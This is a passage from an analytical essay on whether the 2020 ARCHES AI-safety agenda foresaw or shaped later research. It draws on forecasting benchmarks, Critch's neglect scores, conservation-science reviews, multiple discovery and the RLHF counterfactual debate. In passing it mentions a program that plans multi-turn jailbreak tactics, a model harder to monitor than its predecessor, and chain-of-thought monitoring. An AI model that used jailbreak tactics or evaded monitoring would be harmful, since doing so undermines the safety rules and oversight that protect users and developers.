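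The dates are a more serious problem. Jiang's model was trained on text up to December 2023, six months after the test period began. Jiang calls this a safety margin, but it is an overlap, so the training text could have included some of the papers the model was supposed to predict. One of the showcase successes, an idea for controlling image generators, matched a paper on a system called IP-Adapter that came out in August 2023, within those six months.

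Jiang also had another language model rate the ideas, and the two groups received almost the same average for overall quality, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on existing papers, those the model rated as more novel tended to score worse on the benchmark (a correlation of −0.29), which takes into account where the matching papers were published and how often they were cited. If human readers' judgments resemble the model's ratings, how visionary ARCHES sounds would be a poor substitute for checking what happened.

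*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, in which a match requires more than similar wording. The benchmark has 624 episodes, one for each of 52 machine-learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025. In each episode, a language model gets information about a topic's papers up to the cutoff and writes five ideas. A program finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A second language model then gives each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for addressing the same problem, using the same method and carrying out the specific idea. A match needs at least 5 points for problem and method together, and at least 2 for specificity.

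One forecast predicted a program that would search for jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into breaking its safety rules) by planning its tactics over several turns of conversation. A later paper describing a program that chose among seven known attacks counted as a match. Another paper, describing a program that discovered its own strategies, addressed the same problem but did not count because it scored only 1 for specificity. A person comparing ARCHES with later work would have to make many equally fine distinctions.

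The forecasting models did best when they worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers. With that method, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of episodes, but only 29.7% of its ideas earned credit. The first figure is much higher because each episode included five ideas and only one had to match. With 29 independent ideas at the same rate, the chance of at least one match would be above 99.99%, so a single ARCHES direction that came true doesn't show that the list as a whole predicted well.

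A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better than GPT-4.1, with at least one match in 94.9% of episodes. Li and colleagues suspected that its ideas were broader, so they had a language model rate 832 forecasts for breadth, from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers or knowing which model had written each forecast. With the summary method, GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.58 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.58. Of all the rated forecasts, 20.5% of the narrowest group had a match, compared with 40.6% of the broadest group. A match for one of the narrowest ideas therefore gives 2.3 bits of information and a match for one of the broadest gives 1.3, because doubling the chance of a match reduces the information by one bit.

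Li and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which required the full 3 points for specificity. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19.2 percentage points to 16.3. This doesn't rule out broad ideas as a cause of the lead because, as they point out, the specificity score measures how closely a paper fits an idea, not how narrow the idea is. "Find better ways to inspect a neural network" is extremely broad, and any paper that presents a better way fits it perfectly. A strict matching rule would therefore not stop the ARCHES labels from scoring well just because they are broad. Li and colleagues don't say how much of the lead is due to breadth, since breadth and matching were only weakly correlated (0.17) and the models differ in other ways.

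The two benchmarks seem to disagree about vague ideas. Jiang found that grand proposals for "holistic frameworks" tended to match nothing, including a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI systems that the judging model had rated 8 out of 10. The benchmarks may disagree because they match ideas to papers differently. The embedding of a vague idea may not be very close to that of any particular abstract, while a judge who asks whether a paper carries out the idea can accept many papers. People who assess old agendas usually work like the judge, so they are more likely to give broad items too much credit.

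Human graders might not settle the matter. In a study of an earlier version of IdeaForecastBench, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was 0.135, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Another person could easily grade one of the partial matches for ARCHES as a yes or a no.

### Critch's scores for neglect

The closest thing to a numerical forecast is a table in Critch's November 2020 follow-up post. He scored ten research areas on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and predicted their scores for 2030. The last column here is the difference between his 2020 and 2030 scores.

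| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (basic theory of decision-makers) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimization | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
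| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several interacting AI systems, tie for the largest predicted fall. The table omits calibration and formal verification, so it helps only with Direction 1. It is also evidence about Critch rather than ARCHES, and he called the scores "entirely subjective".

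Critch defined neglect by comparing how much technical progress an area has made with how much he thinks it needs. He said explicitly that the scores do not measure "buzz", though buzz can lead to progress later. The growing number of interpretability papers therefore doesn't by itself show that his forecast was right. Neglect can grow while a field is booming if AI systems become harder to understand faster than researchers' tools improve.

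The forecast is not due until 2030. If neglect fell at a steady rate, interpretability would score about 3.6 in late 2026. The evidence is mixed. Researchers now have circuit tracing, but GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Someone who weighs the need more heavily than the progress could reasonably say interpretability is as neglected as it was in 2020.

Critch based his forecast on the expectation that companies would find poor interpretability was holding up product development and would invest in it. He added that he might become less enthusiastic if all the work served commercial or military aims. Anyone scoring the forecast would therefore have to decide whether a tool that only helps engineers fix a product counts as progress. AI companies have since done much of the best-known interpretability research, but that doesn't show they did it to speed up their products,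 and several gave safety as a reason.

Critch's forecast for interpretability also continues the trend in his own scores. He had neglect falling by 2 points in the five years to 2020, and at the same rate, by 4 points, over the next ten. If every area's trend is extended this way, stopping at zero, neglect falls most in interpretability and computational social choice. Critch instead predicted the largest falls for interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he expected to grow because it produces useful training tasks for learning algorithms. If interpretability has progressed faster than most areas, that will not show whether his judgement was better than extrapolation, so multi-agent reinforcement learning is the better test.

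A ranking test would avoid having to decide what 2 out of 10 means. In 2030, somebody could ask researchers who have not seen the table how far progress fell short of need in each area in 2020, and how far it falls short in 2030. Their average answers would rank the ten areas by how much the shortfall shrank. If the order were random, interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning would take the top two places one time in 45, so that result would be worth 5.5 bits. Interpretability would be in the top two one time in five, so that result alone would be worth 2.3 bits. The researchers should rate progress and need separately, since people who agree that a field has advanced may disagree about how much progress it needed. Comparing the whole order would add little, because Critch predicted the same fall of 1 point for six of the ten areas.

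Even one of these results would be stronger evidence of foresight than all three ARCHES labels in the table above. A forecaster who predicts that interpretability will advance more than eight other areas has to say which areas will advance less. ARCHES avoided this by declining to rank its directions.

### Two reviews from conservation science

Conservation scientists have revisited their own lists after about ten years. One list came from a horizon scan, a systematic search for threats and opportunities that a field has not yet recognized. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon) traces the idea partly to the biofuel policies of 2006, whose environmental harm had surprised conservationists. The first global scan took place in 2009, and *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010) lists the resulting 15 topics.

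*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how each topic in the scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The success rate is 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones count too. If those rates are used as base rates for a similar scan, a success carries 1.6 bits of information on the first standard and 0.45 on the second.

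People who retell such results tend to choose the standard that makes the list look best. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that almost all of the 15 issues had become more important, and named changes in denitrifying bacteria as an exception. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports the groups of five and six topics that did better, but leaves readers to work out that the other four did poorly.

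The review was also not blind. Eight of its nine authors had helped write the original scan, so they had an interest in the result, even if they judged it fairly. They did report the three failures. The review had no comparison list. Participants rank the topics they consider, so the ones that narrowly missed the final 15 would have been a good control group. If a third of those had also had widespread effects by 2019, the scanners' votes would have added no predictive value.

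Still, the scan was a harder test than the ARCHES labels. The organisers wanted little-known topics with a realistic chance of mattering, so they would have rejected transparency, calibration and formal verification, which already had large literatures in 2020. Getting five of 15 obscure topics right is more impressive than getting three of three familiar ones. Sutherland and Ockendon found that the best issues were often specific, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, and that vague or general ones were hard to respond to.

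The other list is closer to ARCHES in purpose. In 2008 conservation scientists and practitioners agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do most for biodiversity. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues rated each question on its current relevance and on the research effort it had received since 2009, but not on whether the list had been right. To measure relevance, they had 222 people each score ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10. To measure effort, they counted review articles, because researchers usually write reviews once a topic has matured.

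On average, a question had about 53 relevant reviews. The importance people gave a question was only weakly correlated with the effort researchers had put into it (0.29), and accounted for about 8% of the variation in effort. Twenty-one questions had above-average relevance and below-average effort, many of them about freshwater ecosystems, the influence of society on people's relations with nature, or whether conservation measures work.

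Of the 6,934 reviews that the team checked after a keyword search, only 2,142 were about the question. A keyword count of "transparency" for ARCHES could easily include as much irrelevant material. People also gave higher scores to questions they knew more about. Questions about new technology got the lowest scores for relevance, and Jucker and colleagues suspect that the respondents were unfamiliar with the subject. A panel of interpretability researchers might likewise undervalue formal verification, so the graders for ARCHES should come from several fields.

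The conservation study also had no control group of questions not on the list, so it can't show that being listed made a question more likely to receive attention. Jucker and colleagues did find that 70 of the 229 papers citing the list used it to justify research on one of its topics, which is a better indication of influence than the number of citations alone.

The same method would suit ARCHES because Critch and Krueger never said which directions would flourish. Somebody could ask researchers to rate all 29 directions without telling them the source, count the relevant reviews of each since 2020, and look for directions with high ratings and few reviews. The calibrated probability that a system is aligned would need a separate entry. If it were grouped under "calibrated confidence reports", the many reviews of ordinary calibration would hide the shortage of reviews on this topic.

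## Evidence about the counterfactual: what would have happened without the list

Any claim that ARCHES steered research from 2020 to 2026 depends on a guess about what researchers would have done without it. ARCHES might have led to work that nobody would otherwise have done, brought forward work that somebody would have done later, or drawn researchers away from other work.

The amount of credit varies from case to case. Suppose a group read ARCHES and published a verification tool in March 2022, and another group would have published the same tool in January 2023. ARCHES gets credit for ten months' use of the tool and for whatever people built with it in that time. Or suppose a researcher spent a year on calibrating judgements about alignment because of ARCHES, and would otherwise have spent it on image classifiers. If the alignment project was worth 8 on some scale and the image project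 would have been worth 5, ARCHES gets credit for 3. If the alignment project was worth only 4, the switch did harm.

### Why growth is weak evidence

Suppose interpretability had a 90% chance of growing after 2020 without ARCHES, and that ARCHES, if it had any influence, raised the chance to 95%. These figures are only for illustration. The growth then favours influence over no influence by a ratio of

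$$\frac{P(\text{growth} \mid \text{influence})}{P(\text{growth} \mid \text{no influence})} = \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that ARCHES was influential should now think it is about 10.5%. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% would take 41 independent items like this one, and ARCHES has only 29 directions.

Even if ARCHES were proven to have had this influence, it would have made the difference in only about one in 19 of the cases in which interpretability grew. Interpretability would have grown anyway in 90 of every 95 such cases, assuming ARCHES never discouraged anyone from working on it.

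An obscure proposal could provide better evidence. If its chance of growing was 5% without the list and 30% with it, growth would be six times as likely with the list, and seeing it would raise the estimated probability that the list had influence from 10% to 40%. The calibrated probability of alignment and the withheld specifications are obscure enough, but neither grew. On the same figures, if one such proposal doesn't grow, the estimate falls from 10% to about 7.6%. Most of the useful evidence therefore has to come from sources other than the topics' growth.

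### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make a discovery independently, it would have happened without any one of them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable*, listed 148 inventions that different people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who also described how famous ideas lose their citations, had collected 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily, and noticed that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the case that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many results that nobody knew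 about and that other scientists discovered again.

The hypothesis is hard to test. When one team publishes, its rivals usually stop, so the record shows a single discovery even if three teams were a few months from the answer. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require re-running history.

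A catalogue of examples also gives no rate, because it omits the discoveries that only one team made. Estimating a rate requires a field in which rival projects leave a record before publication. Structural biologists deposit their data on a protein before they publish, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could find teams that had worked on the same protein without seeing each other's results. The chance of another team publishing first was roughly 8%. This is much lower than Merton's hypothesis might suggest, but it counts only teams that were working at the same time. It leaves out any team that would have started two years later, which also matters for the counterfactual.

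The delay before a discovery is repeated can matter more than the number of discoverers. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists arrived at them independently around 1900. This counts as a multiple discovery, but biologists could have had the laws 34 years earlier if they had read Mendel. In 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of LessWrong for examples of highly counterfactual discoveries, meaning ones that nobody else was close to making. He argued that researchers who want to make a difference should study these cases, because the discoveries on the familiar lists of simultaneous discoveries would have happened anyway.

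Naming a research problem is usually easier than solving it, so agendas should overlap more than discoveries do. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch listed five earlier agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, one of which already included verification. New agendas were appearing about once a year, so even without ARCHES, transparency, calibration and verification would probably have appeared in other agendas before long.

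Critch thought ARCHES was distinctive for its constant attention to extinction. He said that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still reads perfectly well if you pretend that existential risk is ridiculous, which is not true of ARCHES. If ARCHES had an effect that no other agenda would have had, it was probably on why people worked on these topics, or on which version of a topic they chose.

Merton's own account leaves some room for a list to matter. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. An agenda can attract attention, but it can't do much about the knowledge and tools. The three labels already had attention in 2020. The probability of alignment lacked both attention and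 tools, and ARCHES could have supplied only the attention.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funding agencies regularly try to steer research, and they keep records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists choose their own topics but also issues calls for particular kinds of research. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that the NIH does both because scientists know best which ideas are promising, but the rewards of priority and prestige may lead them to prefer topics that society values less.

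In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these calls to measure how willing scientists are to change direction. He had data on 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. A well-funded call on an unfamiliar topic might draw as many applications from a group of scientists as a poorly funded call on a familiar one. The difference in money is then roughly the amount needed to offset the unfamiliarity. Myers describes his estimates as the first of their kind.

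A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that money and familiarity both affected who applied, but familiarity mattered much more. The abstract of the study's 2018 version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size qualitatively small. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the switching costs as large. It adds that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists apply for them.

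ARCHES offered no money, so if $1 million a year buys a small change of direction, the paper should not have moved many established researchers very far. Switching from calibrating image classifiers to estimating the probability that a powerful AI system is aligned is also a large change, because the methods and data for the new problem don't exist yet.

Changing topics is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. Biomedical scientists have laboratories, animals and trained staff suited to one topic, whereas a machine-learning student can start on a new problem with the same computer. The topics of the NIH calls were also not random. Congress regularly asks for research on particular diseases, and these often appear in the calls, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

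Myers also measured how much compensation scientists need to change topic when they may see no other reason to do so. ARCHES addressed readers who already worried about extinction, and some of them would have changed topic without compensation if they had known what to work on. ARCHES is therefore more likely to have influenced students and newcomers than people with established research programmes.

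### Testimony

A researcher's statement that a document led to a project is better evidence than growth, because people rarely credit a document that had no effect on them. Suppose a researcher whom ARCHES influenced had a 20% chance of publicly crediting it with their choice of topic, and one whom it did not influence had a 1% chance. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that ARCHES had influenced a particular researcher, public credit would raise that to 69%, while silence would lower it only to about 8%.

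The replies to Critch's November 2020 post need careful reading, because most concern the post rather than ARCHES. A researcher posting as adamShimi wrote that a friend had just asked him what to study for a PhD to help with existential safety. He had suggested interpretability and was glad he could also send the friend Critch's post. This is a case of someone using Critch's advice, but the friend had already heard about interpretability from adamShimi.

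Another commenter, Sammy Martin, had read ARCHES closely enough to quote its passage on studying how AI systems behave in social dilemmas, and he was working on a similar problem. But he said his research built on a paper about learning algorithms in repeated votes, and he did not credit ARCHES with his choice of topic. His topic also belongs to the part of ARCHES about several AI systems, not to Directions 1 to 3. Koen Holtman wrote that he already chose research topics by the principle Critch recommended, and that it had led him to quite different conclusions. He ranked interpretability lower than Critch did.

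Lucas Perry, who interviewed Critch for the Future of Life Institute, said the conversation had changed his views, especially on which safety problems industry would solve without help. Because Perry was a podcast host, that change could have affected research only through his listeners.

None of these people reported starting work on transparency, calibration or verification because of ARCHES. But they are a tiny, unrepresentative group, and most wrote within months of its publication. Better evidence would come from course reading lists, PhD applicants' research statements, and grant applications or calls for proposals, which record reasons for doing something before anyone knows how it turned out. A reading list would show only that students encountered ARCHES. An application that cites it as the reason for a project on, for example, faithful explanations would be much stronger evidence,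 although applicants have an incentive to cite whatever they think the funder likes.

ARCHES clearly affected Critch, whose views on research priorities came mostly from the two years he spent on it. Its effect on Krueger is less certain. He had also helped write a 2018 agenda on how AI systems can learn what people want, and would probably have kept working on alignment in some form.

### The dispute over human feedback

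Alignment researchers have argued at length about what would have happened without work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people judge favourably. Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT made the technique famous, he published a defence of his work against critics who thought it had sped up dangerous AI development.

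Christiano argued that his work on RLHF was useful because most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, and nobody could study the approach's deeper problems until somebody had made a basic version work. He argued that it did little harm because RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, simpler methods did nearly as well, and the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that other people would develop it. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

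Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. In his view, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment. He also denied that the work was inevitable. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was about two and a half years), and that the only other laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

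Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He said people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought the two of them disagreed more generally about how much of history depends on chance.

Two well-informed people disagreed enormously about the effect of RLHF, even though the people involved are known, the projects have dates and the product is famous. ARCHES has left far less evidence, so we shouldn't expect a precise answer about its effect. But the RLHF dispute does suggest two checks.

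Habryka objected that defenders of RLHF excused its harm by saying other people would have done the work anyway, yet claimed credit for its benefit by saying their own work made a difference. Credit and blame have to be judged against the same baseline. If companies would have developed transparency tools without ARCHES, it deserves neither credit for any gain in safety nor blame for the more complex systems that Critch and Krueger feared such tools would permit. Someone could still argue that ARCHES changed who did the work or what they aimed at, but would need evidence of that change.

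Christiano objected that Habryka gave single events so much credit for AI investment that the total would far exceed 100%. He listed several causes that have to share the credit, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the surprising effectiveness of the underlying technology. The growth of interpretability also has many possible causes, including the circuits papers, the commercial success of language models and the founding of Anthropic. Adding up the shares exposes exaggeration, but counterfactual credit doesn't have to total 100%. If a project needed both a grant and a student who had read ARCHES, each gets full credit, because the project would not have happened if either had been missing.

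### What companies would have done anyway

Critch and Krueger predicted that people would pursue many of the directions, "at least in some form", for reasons unrelated to extinction. That qualification is important because the profitable form of a direction may leave out what they wanted most.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch divided safety problems by whether solving them would be profitable. He thought the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants would not be neglected, because customers pay for it. He said the idea of aligning a system with its user dates from 2002 and is so obvious that nobody cites the source. In his view, research on it was taking off because AI had become useful, not because people feared extinction.

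He placed transparency in between, saying it was "not yet profitable, but it will be". He took the lack of job advertisements for transparency engineers as a sign that poor understanding of systems was not yet holding up new products. He advised people to enter the field early and expected them to be in high demand within ten years. If he was right about the market, the growth of interpretability later in that decade owes little to ARCHES or any other agenda.

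In the years before the market arrived, a researcher who entered the field because of ARCHES in 2020 might have brought some results forward by two or three years. But people were already working on transparency for other reasons. Olah and colleagues had begun publishing on circuits before ARCHES came out, and those who moved to Anthropic continued that work at a company founded with safety as its stated purpose. This work didn't depend on ARCHES, though ARCHES could have added people to it.

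By the reasoning Critch applied to robustness in the interview, companies would have worked on ordinary calibration without ARCHES. He thought robustness needed no help from people worried about extinction, since there was no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would ignore it. His example was a car that had learned to drive in dry conditions, noticed that rain was very different from its training, and pulled over. The car acted cautiously because its confidence was low, as Direction 2 proposes. Companies have a similar reason to work on calibration, because a user who can't tell a model's good answers from the ones it made up has a reason to stop paying for it. There is no comparable market for the probability that a system is aligned, so ARCHES could have made more difference there, but no research followed.

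Only certain industries, such as aviation, faced strong commercial pressure for formal verification. A chatbot company could sell its product without proving anything about it. ARCHES could therefore have changed what verification specialists worked on more easily than whether they worked at all. The programme on guaranteed safe AI is the kind of change to look for, but its known link to earlier agendas is through Russell.

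Even when companies do the research, people disagree about its effect on safety. Christiano and Critch debated this under Critch's post, using robustness as the example. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If the required level is 90 on some scale and better research gets a system there in one year instead of two, the company releases it a year earlier with the same reliability. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. If a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to 150, research that raises reliability from 80 to 90 lets the company release the system at a speed of 60 instead of 70, so the product is slower but safer. The same question applies to calibration and verification. On Critch's assumption, an agenda that brought this research forward would mostly have brought the products forward too.

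### Whether research makes rules possible

Critch had an argument for working on these topics that doesn't depend on their staying neglected for long. In the November post, he wrote that technical research can help most by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. These demands are for things like fairness or the avoidance of extinction, rather than the better products that customers ask for. His example of a company responding to such a demand was Twitter's policy on civic integrity, which he attributed to pressure from employees and the public.

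The argument has three steps. Researchers first anticipate a demand that will arise in the next 10 to 30 years. They then legitimize it by publishing methods that show it can be met, since lawmakers rarely require what looks impossible. Finally, companies use the methods to meet it. Companies can dismiss a demand more easily when the method is ten years of research away than when it is one year away, and once one company has met the demand, the others have little excuse not to. Critch warned against exaggerating how complete a solution is, because false claims of feasibility would eventually discredit true ones.

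He thought interpretability could make developers less likely to misjudge their own systems and help outsiders hold them to account before anything went wrong. He thought the most important benefit might be that institutions and countries may find it easier to cooperate and agree on treaties if they can see how each other's AI systems work.

If the argument is right, speeding up research slightly could have a lasting effect. Laws come up for debate only occasionally, and if a method is ready a year too late, the next opportunity may be a decade away. So ARCHES could have mattered a good deal by persuading a few people to start early, even if companies later did most of the research.

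Commenters doubted that a lack of techniques was holding back regulation. Holtman had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of which contained AI. Regulators required the company to document every step of development and testing, audited the documents, and could keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same rules on developers of powerful AI without waiting for any advance in interpretability. Another commenter, William_S, asked for more detailed examples of demands that a lack of research would delay.

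Later events give Holtman some support. Of the demands in Directions 1 to 3, developers have come closest to accepting the one for safety arguments before deployment. That demand advanced through documentation and review borrowed from other industries, without anyone having to prove a new theorem first. Chain-of-thought monitoring fits Critch's argument better, because researchers had found ways to measure monitorability before Kokotajlo called for an industry-wide standard.

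Both examples are relevant to whether the mechanism works, but a claim that ARCHES started it would require evidence for a longer chain of events.

1. Somebody began work on a method because of ARCHES, or began earlier than they would have. A dated research proposal or an acknowledgement could show this.
2. The method was convincing by the time officials or companies were writing a rule.
3. The people writing the rule relied on it. An official impact assessment might cite the method as proof that companies could comply.
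4. Without the method, they would have dropped, weakened or delayed the rule. The best evidence would be an earlier draft without the requirement, or a company that called it impossible and later withdrew the objection.

If each step had a 30% chance given the steps before it, the chance of the whole chain happening for any one method would be less than 1%. ARCHES made many proposals and there have been many rules, so the whole chain could have happened in at least one case. But none of the examples above includes evidence for the first step, and without that step the others don't support crediting ARCHES, however well they support Critch's argument.

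Demand for this kind of work also predated ARCHES. Critch described interpretability research as a response to an existing demand, and thought it even more important to prepare for future ones. The European data protection law that took effect in 2018 entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2020, three months before ARCHES, the European Commission published a white paper proposing that developers of high-risk AI keep records and that their systems at least correctly reflect their own level of accuracy. The first proposal resembles the record-keeping that ARCHES recommends under transparency, and the second is close to a demand for calibration.
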